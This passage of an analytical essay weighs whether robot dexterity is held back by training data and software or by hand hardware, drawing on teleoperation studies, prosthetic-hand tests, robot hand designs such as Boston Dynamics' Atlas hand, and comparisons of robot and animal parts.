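Sawtell-Rickson's own total is 20,000 years, apparently calculated from fewer tokens. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts the training sets of the biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens, so Goldberg's figure is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate.

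Goldberg's next claim, that at current rates a robot with as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years, is less secure. In a UC Berkeley News interview that appears in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data. That is true for one operator, but a company can hire thousands. The 100,000-year gap is 876 million hours, which about 440,000 people could record in a year at 2,000 hours each. At a hypothetical wage of $10 an hour, this would cost about $9 billion.

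Generalist AI was adding over 10,000 hours of data a week to its dataset in November 2025. At that rate, it would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's total. The dataset then nearly doubled in five months, and if it kept nearly doubling every five months, it would reach the total in about five years. Goldberg doubts such extrapolations, and said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that sustained exponential growth is extremely rare outside microchips.

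### Where more data could come from

Simulation can produce robot data as fast as computers allow. Goldberg accepts that it works well for flying and walking, where small errors rarely matter. In manipulation, whether a grasp holds depends on friction and tiny deformations, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass. Vedder is more optimistic and expects the winning method to involve copying real scenes into a simulator, practising there by reinforcement learning, and returning to the real robot. Astra may make the copying easier. Huxiu describes a researcher who gave Astra recordings of a robot at work, which it used to rebuild the scene in a simulator and set the physical parameters. A rebuilt scene could still have the wrong friction, so this method doesn't yet resolve Goldberg's objection.

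Video of people is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, and Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* estimates that users add nearly that much every year. In an essay on world models for robotics, Jang calls human experience the only source that can grow large enough. Eight billion people awake for 16 hours a day accumulate 876 million waking hours in about ten minutes.

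Ordinary video doesn't record exactly how the fingers moved, and software cannot yet recover this accurately from a flat image. Wearable sensors and handheld grippers largely avoid that problem because they can measure movement directly. Generalist AI reports that it pretrained GEN-1 without robot data, and that about an hour on a robot was then enough for each of its featured tasks. Goldberg's objection therefore applies more to YouTube videos than to the newer datasets.

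Nair argues in *Scaling Blind* that no amount of video can teach a robot to compare its options, because a video shows only the grasp a person chose, not what would have happened if they had grasped an inch to the left. This claim is too strong, because across millions of recordings, different people grasp similar cups in different places, and some of them drop the cup. But the recordings don't show why each person chose a particular grasp, so a policy may copy a choice that suited only that situation. Practice on a robot or in a good simulator can supply the missing comparisons.

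Goldberg prefers to collect training data from working robots. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. He recommends combining learned policies with older engineering methods, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, to get robots into paid work, then using the data they record to teach related skills. A fleet of 10,000 robots running day and night would record 100,000 years of data in ten years. But most industrial robots repeat one motion, so their data would add little variety.

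### Whether tokens and hours are comparable

A network may learn different amounts from a token of text and a second of robot data. Wing VC notes that 30 frames of a gripper slowly approaching a cup contain much less information than 30 tokens of text. By that reasoning, the true gap is even wider than the gap measured in years. Wing VC also quotes Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, who said his company's data was only 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets for models trained on several kinds of input. Levine's and Goldberg's figures differ by a factor of at least a thousand because they compare different things.

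Goldberg thinks movement needs more examples than language because a sentence is a single line of words, while a hand has about 20 degrees of freedom. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ strings of ten words. If each of 20 joints can take ten positions, a sequence of ten hand postures has 10²⁰⁰ possibilities. But nearly all of these sequences are useless, just as nearly all strings of words are nonsense. A network has to learn the structure of the useful ones, and the joints of a human hand mostly move together in a few patterns. Goldberg sees a "glimmer of hope" in networks that compress images to 100 or 200 bits, since movements may compress in a similar way.

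A language model's training set is also a poor guide to how much data a robot needs just to handle objects, because it covers law, chemistry and dozens of languages. A squirrel becomes good at opening nuts within a few years at most, which shows that some combination of inherited structure, body and learning method can work with far less than 100,000 years of individual experience. Goldberg's figure is an estimate of how much data it might take to repeat the language models' success by the same method, not a minimum for animal-level manipulation.

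### Whether missing data is a software limit

Missing data is best counted as a software limit if existing devices could record it, and otherwise as a body-hardware limit. When such devices exist, developers can collect the data elsewhere, retrain the policy and improve the robot without changing its parts. GEN-1 is an example, since people wearing sensors supplied nearly all of its data.

Better or cheaper hardware can still be the best way to obtain the data. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) prices a capable pair of arms at about $2,000 and argues that cheap, useful robots will generate the data to make later robots more useful. A lower price can therefore lead to a better policy for all the robots, even though it doesn't make any one of them more dexterous. In that case, software would limit what the robot can do, and the cost of hardware would limit how much data the company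 can collect.

Lack of touch sensing is the main candidate for a hardware limit. Potter notes that teleoperators often cannot feel what the robot is holding, which makes their movements clumsy and the recordings less useful for teaching dexterity. Recording more hours with the same equipment would not fix this. A sensing glove could record the missing forces from people's hands, but a robot without touch sensors could use that data only to the extent that it can infer force from what it sees. Cameras were enough for the key and peanut butter tasks. When the fingers hide the contact from the cameras, the robot may need fingertips with touch sensors as well as new data.

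## Tests in which people control robot hands and grippers

A person controlling a robot already knows how to handle objects, so a shortage of robot data hardly matters. The operator can therefore substitute for much better software, as in Hausman's argument.

### The argument from teleoperation

People already control fairly cheap robots to do useful chores, such as folding sheets, moving boxes and getting around cluttered rooms. The argument is that if a program could control the same robots as well as an ordinary person with the same sensors and hours of practice, and was cheap to run, robots would be so profitable that companies would soon build them in enormous numbers. The right software would be enough to make this happen, even if the robots' bodies never improved.

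There is good evidence that people can do chores through robots. In *HumDex* (Heng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), operators wearing motion-sensing gloves and body trackers controlled a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, with two hands that each had 20 degrees of freedom. In 60 attempts at each task, the operators opened an office door 57 times, put a basket on a shelf 58 times and hung a towel on a hanger 50 times.

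Some capable robots are also fairly cheap. In *Pixel*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a wheeled humanoid with two simple grippers that costs under $15,000 to assemble. Operators used it to vacuum up spilled pepper flakes, hang up a person's jacket and fetch a snack from a drawer.

The condition that the program has the same sensors as the operator is harder to meet. Pixel's operators stand near the robot and watch it directly, partly because delayed video in a headset can make people dizzy, so they may see things that the robot's cameras miss. Using only the robot's three cameras, the policies still did fairly well on the same three chores, averaging 78.7% on a score for how much of each task they completed.

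It is less certain that matching an operator would be profitable, because operators are slow. *DexViTac* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people using a pipette, wiping a whiteboard, inserting a marker pen and collecting fruit took an average of 13.1 seconds with bare hands and 112.3 seconds by teleoperation. A robot working at the teleoperated speed for 24 hours would do what a person does by hand in just under three. The paper also reports that operators recorded 84 demonstrations an hour, or one every 43 seconds. At that rate, the robot would do about seven hours of human work a day. Either output could pay for a cheap, reliable robot, but neither guarantees huge profits.

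Even if every premise holds, the argument is only about doing useful chores, which is a lower standard than animal-level manipulation. A robot that takes five minutes to fold a sheet might be worth buying, but it would be much slower than a person.

### Comparing bare hands, an operator and a policy

A fuller test compares the scores of a person with bare hands (H), a person controlling the robot (T), and the robot on its own (R) on the same task. H − T is the loss from the robot's body and the controls together, and T − R is the loss from replacing the person with a policy.

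Chopsticks make a good test because people can hold the same tool that the robot holds. Ke, Kamat and colleagues (2020), in *Telemanipulation with Chopsticks*, had 25 people pick up foam, a chip, a nut, a pencil and a glass ball. In some trials they used chopsticks directly. In others they moved a tracked pair, and a robot arm copied the movements with its own pair. They took significantly longer with the robot, and could not feel what it touched.

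Yet they succeeded on the first try about as often with the robot as by hand. They did best with the robot on the chip, the nut and the ball, probably because its motors could grip more firmly than tired fingers. To squeeze harder, an operator closed the tracked chopsticks to a gap narrower than the object, and the controller turned the difference into force. On this task, the robot's body and controls made people slower and less comfortable but had little effect on how often they succeeded.

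In a second experiment, reported in *Grasping with Chopsticks*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how well the robot performed without a human operator. They used the same set-up for collecting data, but with a small cube and two small balls. An expert operator picked up the objects 82.7% of the time. A simple policy trained on the expert's recordings succeeded 37.3% of the time, and changes to the software alone raised this to 80%. A tracking system supplied the position of each object, so the test left out much of the problem of vision.

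The researchers also replayed successful recordings with each object in exactly the same place. The robot succeeded 86.7% of the time. Those movements had worked once, so the failures were probably due to the arm, whose position could be off by 1 to 6 millimetres. Better software might have corrected some of these errors by tracking the chopstick tips.

*Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) covers two other tasks, tossing objects into bins and turning a cup before setting it on a saucer. Operators worked for 15 minutes with their bare hands, 15 with a handheld gripper, and 15 with a space mouse, a knob that they pushed and twisted to move a robot arm. With the space mouse, they arranged cups at less than 16% of their bare-handed speed and never completed a toss. A robot trained on recordings from the handheld gripper placed the cup correctly in all 20 tests and tossed 105 of 120 objects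 into the right bin.

The table shows these results alongside those from the humanoid and from the four tasks in *DexViTac*. A dash means the researchers did not test people with bare hands.

| Task | Bare hands | Person controlling the robot | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up small objects with chopsticks | Similar to teleoperation, with other objects | 82.7% success | 37.3%, then 80% with better software |
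| Placing a cup on a saucer | Full speed | Under 16% of full speed | 20 of 20 |
| Tossing objects into bins | Full speed | No success in 15 minutes | 105 of 120 |
| Pipetting, wiping, inserting a pen, collecting fruit | 13.1 seconds | 112.3 seconds | 86% success |
| Five household and shop tasks on a humanoid | – | 91% success | 77% success |

Researchers usually time the people and count the robot's successes, so the gap between hands and teleoperation is hard to compare with the gap between teleoperation and autonomous control. On the humanoid, the policy's success rate was 14 percentage points lower than the operators', a loss that better software could presumably recover. The gap between hands and teleoperation is mainly in speed and varies widely. In *Exo-ViHa* (2025), wiping a whiteboard by teleoperation took only about twice as long as by hand. A complete comparison would record speed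 and success for hands, teleoperation and autonomous control.

### Why an operator's score is a lower bound

Let B be the best score that any controller, human or machine, could get from a given body. The operator's score, T, cannot exceed B. H − T therefore overestimates the loss due to the body, because some of that gap comes from the controls. T − R underestimates what better software could add, because perfect software would reach B. Both errors make the body look worse than it is. The tossing task is an extreme case, because T was zero but the robot's own score showed that B was at least 87.5%.

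This rule does not apply when operators watch the scene directly. They may score higher than any program could with the robot's cameras, in which case part of T − R is due to the sensors.

Delay is one reason operators fall short of B. In the tossing task, the robot's program corrected for known delays in its cameras and motors. When the researchers turned this correction off, successful tosses fell from 87.5% to 57.5%, while grasping hardly suffered. An operator has to learn to anticipate delays that a program can correct for by calculation.

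Poor mapping between the operator's hand and the robot's can hurt performance even more. One of the humanoid's tasks was to hold a barcode scanner and pull its trigger with a spare finger. When cameras tracked the operator's fingers, the scanner hid them from view, and the operators failed all 60 attempts. With sensor gloves, they succeeded in 54 of 60. The robot's hand was the same in both tests, but someone who had seen only the first result could easily have blamed it for the failures.

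In *From One Hand to Multiple Hands* (2022), 17 people found a simulated hand shaped like their own easier to control than three standard robot hands. In *DEX-Mouse* (2026), people were faster and more successful when they wore a robot hand on their arm than when they operated the same hand from a distance. When wearing it, they did not have to translate between their own position and the robot's, which probably helped most when they put a peg in a hole.

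The choice of controls can also double the pace of work. In *MimicTouch* (2023), people doing a task that depends on touch completed 104 usable demonstrations an hour when they used their hands directly. They completed 44 an hour with one kind of teleoperation and 19 with a space mouse.

### Working without touch

Most operators cannot feel what the robot's fingers touch. Losing this sense can by itself impair grip control, even in human hands. In the 1980s, the physiologists Roland Johansson and Göran Westling, at Umeå University in Sweden, had people lift small objects covered in materials such as silk or sandpaper. People normally squeeze harder when the surface is slippery, but these volunteers stopped doing so once a local anaesthetic had numbed their fingertips.

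Brooks describes a film from Johansson's laboratory in which a person picks up a match and lights it. With numbed fingertips, the person fumbles and takes roughly four times as long. The hand's bones and muscles still work normally, so the difference is due to the loss of touch.

These experiments suggest that missing touch may explain much of why teleoperation is slow. But the volunteers lost their sense of touch suddenly, after relying on it all their lives. They might have improved a lot with months of practice, and a policy trained without touch might learn to rely on sight from the start. The chopstick operators did well without feeling the robot's grip, perhaps because the robot's motors held on without further adjustment.

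Giving operators information about force produces smaller gains. In *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026), an operator assembled gears through a virtual-reality headset. Without force information, 85 of 100 attempts succeeded, in 75 minutes. When the headset displayed force and touch readings, 93 succeeded, in 65 minutes. The operator saw these readings as numbers or images, which are a poor substitute for feeling in the fingers. The robot's policy, working alone, succeeded 60% of the time. It was 25 percentage points below the operator without force information, a larger gap than the 15 points between that operator and a perfect score.

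Automatic control of finger force has had mixed results. *DexTeleop-0* (2026) tested software that adjusts a robot's finger joints while a person controls the rest. With this software, novices putting a peg in a hole pressed less hard with the thumb, at an average of 3.57 newtons instead of 3.86, but succeeded less often.

### Surgeons and dentists working through robots

Surgery allows a cleaner comparison than most household tasks because a robot can hold the same instrument that a surgeon would. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues, 2026) tested three eye surgeons, six trainees and seven novices, who guided an instrument to five targets inside a simulated eye, both by hand and through a robot. Everyone reached every target without injuring the eye. The robot trials took about three times as long (111 seconds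 compared with 37), and people broke the motion into 3.5 times as many separate movements.

The operators had no force feedback, but other features of the robot also slowed them. For precision, the controls scaled each hand rotation down to a third. The robot had a speed limit, and its joints could tilt the instrument by only 8 degrees in each direction. Over four trials, people became much faster and smoother and were still improving at the end. The measures that depended on the speed limit and the joint range changed least. Practice can therefore help to separate the effects of unfamiliar controls from those of the robot's own limits, since practice cannot move a joint past its stop.

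Dental cleaning through a robot with force feedback was closer to manual speed. In *Haptic bilateral teleoperation system for free-hand dental procedures* (2025), three groups had median times of 147.5 to 162 seconds per tooth, compared with 115.5 seconds for dentists working by hand in an earlier study. Participants were 20.4% faster on their second trial and another 23.2% faster on their third, so the gap might close with practice. The robots and tasks differed too much for the smaller gap to be good evidence that force feedback helps. A proper test would have the same surgeons do the same procedure on the same robot with and without force feedback.

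Older surgical results also show a gap in software. In *Applying Depth-Sensing to Automated Surgical Manipulation with a da Vinci Robot* (2020), a surgical trainee used a da Vinci surgical robot to move blocks between pegs. The trainee needed 61 seconds with one arm and 41.5 with two, and was significantly faster than the program that controlled the same robot. The trainee was the only participant and did two sessions of each version.

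### People with artificial hands

A prosthetic hand or hook replaces a person's fingers but leaves the brain and most of the arm in place. The roboticist Dmitry Berenson, quoted by Columbia Engineering, pointed out in 2018 that people with simple hooks can tie their shoes, make a sandwich and get dressed. He concluded that "we know it's possible if you have the right intelligence behind it".

This is good evidence that many daily tasks do not require five fingers. It is weaker evidence about robots, because someone with one hook usually has a natural hand to do the harder part of a task. Many hooks are also connected by a cable to a shoulder harness, so the wearer can feel how hard the hook is pulling. Berenson's examples don't show how quickly people with hooks do these tasks.

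The Box and Blocks Test measures speed by counting how many small wooden blocks a person can move over a partition, one at a time, in one minute. According to *Hand Extension Robot Orthosis (HERO) Grip Glove*, able-bodied people over 75 move more than 60 on average. Users of myoelectric hands, which respond to electrical signals from the remaining muscles, are much slower. *A Multi-User Transradial Functional-Test Socket* gives an average of 21 blocks for the largest group of these users it cites, which had 17 people.

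Better hands have narrowed the gap only slightly. *A high-dexterity soft neuroprosthetic hand for daily activities* reports that four users of a new soft hand averaged between 18.7 and 28.7 blocks, compared with 14.3 to 24 for existing hands. Its designers credit a hardware change, a finger shape that makes the pinch more stable. But even a two-fingered gripper can pick up a block, so a shortage of fingers cannot explain why these users move less than half as many blocks as people over 75. Weak control signals and missing touch are more likely causes. The test is therefore a better measure of how hard artificial hands are to control than of what they could do.

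### People holding robot grippers

A person using a handheld gripper works with fingers like the robot's but keeps a human arm and has no delay. *Universal Manipulation Interface* allows a rough comparison of this method with bare hands and with a space mouse controlling a robot arm. People arranged cups with the gripper at 48% of the speed with bare hands. With the space mouse and robot arm, they worked at less than a third of the speed with the gripper. At least for that task, simple fingers slowed people less than the arm and its controls did. Some of the slowdown with the gripper also came from its weight and bulk rather than the shape of its fingers.

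Pixel's designers made a lighter version that people wear on their fingers. Tao and colleagues found that twelve people tidied pillows and poured beads from one wine glass to another 4.2 to 6.2 times as fast with it as by teleoperation. The wearable version's fingers are shaped much like the robot's, so they cannot account for the difference in speed.

The feel of a handheld gripper also affects how quickly people work. The gripper in *FOMI* (2026) passes more of the contact force to the user's hand than the one in *Universal Manipulation Interface*. People completed an average of 17.8 demonstrations in ten minutes with the FOMI gripper and 13.8 with the other. The FOMI gripper also has a more supportive handle, which may explain part of the gain.

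The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, found that even practised operators with a handheld two-fingered gripper struggled to use a ratchet, turn a screwdriver or hold a nail steady while hammering it. The operators were not working with a delay or remote controls, so neither could be the cause. In response, the institute designed a gripper with a double thumb and two fingers. It has three degrees of freedom that the user controls and two more that adapt to the object.

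### What operators still cannot do

When people cannot do a task through a robot, their failure is evidence that the robot's hardware is the limit only if better controls don't solve the problem. Better controls have solved several such failures. In the gear-assembly project, for example, operators had trouble rotating an object within the robot's fingers, but a trained helper policy did it reliably with the same hand.

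| What operators struggled to do | What solved the problem, or might | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Toss objects with a space mouse | A policy trained on handheld-gripper recordings | Controls |
| Pull a scanner's trigger with camera tracking | Sensor gloves | Controls |
| Rotate an object within the robot's fingers | A trained helper policy | Controls |
| Use a screwdriver or ratchet with a two-fingered gripper | A gripper with more degrees of freedom | Body |

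Tool use with a two-fingered gripper is the best evidence for a hardware limit, but it is not conclusive. Many robot wrists can turn much further than a human wrist, so a robot might drive a screw by spinning its whole gripper, which a person holding the same gripper cannot do. A similar trick would be harder to find for tools that need one finger to move while the others hold on. A gripper's shape can set a firmer limit. In Physical Intelligence's tests, the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

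Strength is another limit that software can't remove. Heng and colleagues report that the humanoid's payload and weak actuators kept them from trying more demanding tasks. The arm also affects speed. In *Open TeleDex* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), operators used the same glove and robot hand with two different arms. Putting a bottle into a holder took 20.1 seconds with one arm and 15.3 seconds with the other. The faster arm may have had better motors or less delay.

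Speed may also be the most general limit. Before training Pixel's policies on recordings from the worn grippers, its designers slowed the movements to half speed because the robot then followed them more reliably. The people who made the recordings had done the task faster with similar fingers, so the limit was in the arm, its motors or the controller that coordinates them. The published test doesn't show which.

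Teleoperation cannot show whether robot fingers could move as fast as a small animal's. A mouse changes its grip in much less time than a person takes to react to a slipping object, so an operator could at most start such a movement and let the robot's own controller finish it.

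## Robot and animal bodies compared part by part

Engineers can also compare physical properties of the parts themselves, such as how many joints a hand can move, how hard it presses and how long it lasts. These measurements don't depend on how well software controls the hand, so weak software can't hide good hardware. But they are a poor guide to which tasks the hand can do.

### How robot hands move their fingers

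A finger is too thin for a powerful motor, so designers have to decide where the motors go and how their force reaches the joints. Most of the hands Pei surveys use linkages, tendons or motors in the hand itself.

The most direct design puts a small motor and gearbox at each joint, inside the finger or palm. Each joint then moves independently, and the motor's angle gives the joint's angle. Often a push on the finger also turns the motor, so the finger yields on contact. These hands are relatively easy to simulate accurately, which helps policies trained in simulation work on the real hand. However, the fingers are fairly weak, and heat builds up in a small space. A hand with many joints needs 16 to 20 motors only 6 to 8 millimetres across, and these account for most of the hand's cost.

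In a linkage hand, each motor drives a set of rigid bars that bend several joints together. Typically, six motors move 11 or 12 joints. These hands are stiff, strong, durable and cheap, and were the usual choice for early humanoids. But joints that share a linkage cannot move separately, so the hand has trouble spreading its fingers or turning an object it is holding. Adding motors reduces this problem. DexLink, an academic design from 2026, uses 16 motors for 20 joints, yet weighs only 320 grams and costs under $400.

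In a tendon hand, motors in the forearm pull cables that bend the fingers, much as forearm muscles do in people. This keeps the fingers light and compliant and allows the hand to have many joints. But the cables rub, stretch and go slack, so the motor's position doesn't reliably indicate the finger's position. Software can correct part of this error. Pei describes a network that predicted the force in the cables to within 3% of the motor's maximum. The network helped real fingertips follow a controller's commands 50% more closely.

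Several hands launched in 2026 combine these designs, with tendons for a strong grip and linkages or motors in the palm for sideways movement. These hybrid hands are the most complicated to build and maintain. Xiaomi's hand uses 26 motors for 21 degrees of freedom.

### Hands side by side

The table compares a human hand and a mouse's forepaw with three commercial robot hands. The Linkerbot O6 uses linkages, the Wuji Hand has its motors in the hand, and the DexHand021 Pro uses tendons. The robot figures are mostly the makers' own, as collected by Pei. A dash means neither Pei's survey nor the animal studies described earlier give a figure.

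| | Human hand | Mouse forepaw | Linkerbot O6 | Wuji Hand | DexHand021 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | At least 21, plus 3 at the wrist | – | 6 | 20 | 22 |
| Force | About 250 to 500 N in a full squeeze | – | Over 29 N per finger | About 15 N at a fingertip | 50 N |
| Speed | Up to 13 piano notes a second | Regrips in about 17 ms | – | – | – |
| Weight | About 420 g | – | – | Under 600 g | – |
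| Touch | About 17,000 nerve fibres on the palm side | – | – | – | Sensors across the palm |
| Response to a slip | About 70 ms | – | – | – | – |
| Self-repair | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Working life | Decades | About two years | – | Over 300,000 cycles | Over 300,000 cycles |
| Price | – | – | About $930 | About $16,000 | – |

The best robot hands now have about as many degrees of freedom as a human hand. Forces are harder to compare, because some makers measure a single fingertip and others the whole grip. The weight of the hand alone can also be misleading, because tendon-driven hands keep their motors outside the hand. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, a long-established research model, weighs about 4.3 kilograms with its forearm, compared with about 1.5 kilograms for the hand and forearm of a 70-kilogram person, muscles included.

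Robot hands lag furthest behind human hands in touch. Xiaomi's hand has 1,500 touch sensors, which is a lot for a robot but less than a tenth of the number of touch fibres in a human hand. Individual sensors can be very sensitive, though. Sanctuary AI reports that those on its hand respond to 5 millinewtons, the weight of about half a gram.

The three makers' listed figures don't include finger speed. The Awiwi hand, an older research hand from the German aerospace centre DLR, stores energy in springs and moves its fingers at up to 3,500 degrees a second, more than five times as fast as its motors could alone. At that speed, a joint would turn 60 degrees in 17 milliseconds, about the time a mouse takes to regrip a seed. Starting and stopping would add time, but motors and springs can evidently produce movements nearly that fast.

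A more practical weakness of robot hands is that they wear out. Pei reports that a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand that lasts 300,000 cycles would wear out in 30 to 38 days. This is only a rough estimate, because wear depends as much on the load as on the number of grasps. Human skin also wears away at work, but it grows back. Some robot hands have partial substitutes for healing. The joints of the open-source ORCA hand pop out of place before they break, and other makers sell sensor-equipped fingers that the owner can replace.

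### Boston Dynamics' four-fingered hand

In October 2026, Boston Dynamics introduced a new hand for its humanoid robot, Atlas, with far fewer joints than most high-end rivals. The Russian news report *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* (Фокин, 2026) describes a thumb with four degrees of freedom and three fingers with three each, for a total of 13, up from seven in the previous hand. The robot can turn an object within its hand, catch one that is slipping, and hold a drill while pressing its button. The fingertips and palm have touch sensors.

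The engineers decided against a little finger after employees spent a day with their own little fingers fastened to their ring fingers, noting what they could no longer do. The team concluded that a fifth digit wasn't worth three more actuators. The test was cheap and sensible, but it probably made the little finger look less useful than it is, since a fastened finger still adds strength to the grip. A day was also too short for anyone to learn new ways of doing the tasks that became difficult, which would make the finger look more useful than it is.

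The designers limited the number of joints to make the hand more reliable. Lee (2026), in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, reproduces part of an IEEE Spectrum article in which Alberto Rodriguez, the company's director of robot behaviour, calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". Rodriguez thinks many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture. In the magazine's own view, any hand that packs everything into a human shape will probably be fragile, expensive or both, and for now such hands are useful only for research and demonstrations.

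In *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида*, Губайловский describes how Boston Dynamics tried to avoid those faults. The hand has 13 identical actuators and no cables running through the joints, where they would wear. Each actuator is a replaceable module, so a technician can fix a finger without rebuilding the hand. The company says the hand can bear a load of over 45 kilograms. The engineers reduced the grip force slightly because earlier versions were stronger than they needed to be.

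Xiaomi reached a different answer from its own study of 1,827 factory procedures. Pei reports that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom held objects stably 15 to 38% more often than hands with 6 to 15, and that the gains shrank beyond 23. The Atlas hand would fall in the 6-to-15 group. But Xiaomi has an interest in the result because it makes a 21-degree hand, and factories need more than stable grasping. A less capable hand that works every day could still be the better purchase. Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* reports that Boston Dynamics engineers expect future robots to look more human, so the company may not stay with four digits.

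### Brooks on touch

Brooks accepts that learning from large datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language processing, but he argued in autumn 2025 that each success depended on engineers first putting the raw signal into a suitable form. Speech systems cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to fit more calls onto a wire. Image networks had a structure modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models break text into common word fragments before learning from it. Engineers already knew which parts of sound and images mattered because people had long recorded and transmitted both.

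People have no established way to record what a fingertip feels, store it and play it back to someone else. The signal is also complicated, since each fingertip has about 1,000 receptors and touch involves fifteen known families of neurons. People who lose only their sense of touch become clumsy at once, as in the experiments with numbed fingertips. Brooks therefore thinks that Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoids on video of people's hands, were collecting the wrong data at great expense. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

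The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that learning must succeed in the future the same way it did in the past. Many newer vision networks have dropped most of the structure borrowed from the visual cortex, and they do at least as well when trained on enough images. A carefully designed front end may therefore be a way to reduce the training data needed rather than a requirement.

Robots without a sense of touch have also done better than Brooks's account suggests. He offered Benjie Holson's household challenges as examples of the dexterity that humanoids lack, but within months Physical Intelligence's robots had completed several of them. Training on first-person video also seems to help. In NVIDIA's *EgoScale* project, policies trained on more hours of it predicted movements more accurately and completed more of their tasks, according to Pei.

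Other results support Brooks. Pei cites the Liber-0 project, which found 10,000 hours of recordings from gloves more useful than two million hours of web video when the final training was the same. The gloves may have helped by tracking the fingers accurately rather than by recording touch, but either way the kind of data mattered more than the amount. Touch data also still lacks a common format, because hands use so many types of touch sensor that recordings from one are hard to reuse on another. Brooks is probably right that the best training data will include contact, but probably too pessimistic about how much a robot can learn without it.

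### Billard on hands

In the *Science* article *In good hands* (2024), the roboticist Aude Billard argues more broadly that data and AI alone will not make robots dexterous. Everyday handling takes constant adjustment, sometimes within milliseconds, as when a package starts to slip or a knife is about to cut into the table. However good the AI, it needs "a body—and specifically hands—suited to the task".

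People cope with slipping packages even though they react more slowly than the controllers in many robots. Unlike a hard plastic finger, a human hand has skin and muscle that yield and cling before any signal reaches the brain. Billard's examples are therefore a better argument for soft, sensitive fingers than for faster control.

Someone who considers software the bottleneck could accept most of this. Billard claims that a robot with unsuitable hands would fall short of human skill even with perfect software, while Hausman claims that software holds back the robots that exist now. The two claims conflict only over whether today's hands already suit the task. The teleoperation results suggest that they do for many household chores, but a two-fingered gripper is probably unsuited to using a ratchet.

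### Why animals outrun robots

The broadest comparison of robot and animal parts concerns legs. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) first compared whole runners on range, agility and robustness in *Why animals can outrun robots*, and found that animals did better on all three. A robot called Ranger walked 65 kilometres on one battery charge, using half as much energy for its weight as a walking person, but a small rock could have tripped it. HAMR-Jr, a robot small enough to stand on a penny, sprints as fast as a cheetah for its size. According to CU Boulder (2024), it moves less well sideways or over bumps, which give a cockroach no trouble.

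The researchers then divided runners into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation, sensing and control. For each, they gathered published figures on representative animals and on technologies that autonomous running robots already use. They adjusted most of the figures for mass or density so that they could compare large and small runners. They did not calculate an overall average because they found no principled way to weight such different animals and machines.

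Body fat stores about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a battery, though batteries deliver more power per kilogram. Carbon fibre is three to five times as stiff as bone for its density and about ten times as strong. Muscles can produce two to five times as much torque, or turning force, per kilogram as motors without gears, but gears can make up the difference. At their peak, motors produce at least ten times as much power per kilogram as muscle, and they waste much less energy. Across all five subsystems, including sensing and control, engineered parts matched or beat biological ones with few exceptions.

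Since the robots' parts are about as good as the animals' but the whole robots are worse, Burden and colleagues conclude that animals' parts work together better. This reasoning by elimination depends on the comparison of parts being complete. One weakness is that the best engineered figures come from different devices. Petrol engines refuel fastest and batteries deliver the most power, but a robot that runs on batteries cannot refuel like a car. Gears that raise a motor's torque also add weight and waste energy. A muscle may therefore be the better compromise even if it is best on few individual measures.

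Software could also explain part of the difference. The study defines control as transmitting and transforming the signals between sensors and actuators. A computer can do that faster than a nervous system and still choose worse movements. Some of what looks like poor integration may therefore be a poor policy, which better training could improve without changing the body.

### From legs to hands

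The results for power matter little for hands, because a robot arm in a factory can draw its electricity from the wall. The results for motors are relevant but probably too favourable to robot hands. Burden and colleagues note that engineered systems perform poorly below a certain size, and a motor 6 millimetres wide is much nearer that limit than the motors in a large robot's leg. They also found that the crystal-based actuators in insect-sized robots produce less torque for their weight than muscle.

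Running and manipulation differ most in the sensing they require. A runner's feet mostly need to sense when and how hard they hit the ground. A hand has to sense where an object touches it, which way the object is slipping and whether the object is bending. Human hands have far more touch sensors than robot hands, so the study's main premise that robot and animal parts are about equally good is false for hands, and poor integration cannot fully explain why robots are clumsy.

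The difference between muscles and motors is still likely to be part of the explanation. According to the study, muscles come in many shapes, spread their weight across the body and can add a degree of freedom wherever an animal needs one. These advantages should matter more in a hand than in a leg, because a hand has much less spare room. A stronger robot finger needs a larger motor, which leaves less room for sensors and makes the finger heavier.

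### What a better part is worth

A better part helps only if the task needs it and the policy can use it. Fingertip force is a simple example. If a robot pinches an object between two fingers, friction has to hold up the object's weight, which sets a limit:

heaviest object = 2 × friction coefficient × force per finger ÷ gravity

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a typical value for a moderately grippy surface, the Wuji Hand's 15 newtons would hold about 1.5 kilograms. BiDexHand, an open-source tendon hand in Pei's survey, averages only 2.14 newtons and would hold about 220 grams, yet it can form all 33 grasps in a standard list. It would need stronger fingers to lift a full carton of milk by the sides, but they would not help it sort buttons.

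More sensors do not always help. Pei cites a study that cut the touch sensors on a Shadow Hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. Most of the sensors added little for that task and policy, though finding a coin in a pocket might need many more. A policy that takes only camera images as input cannot use touch sensors until its developers redesign and retrain it. Extra joints require similar work, because the policy has to learn to control them.

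Counting parts also reveals little about how well an animal can handle objects. A squirrel can open a peanut while gripping it with its two thumbs, though this grip uses fewer joints than nearly all other hands do.

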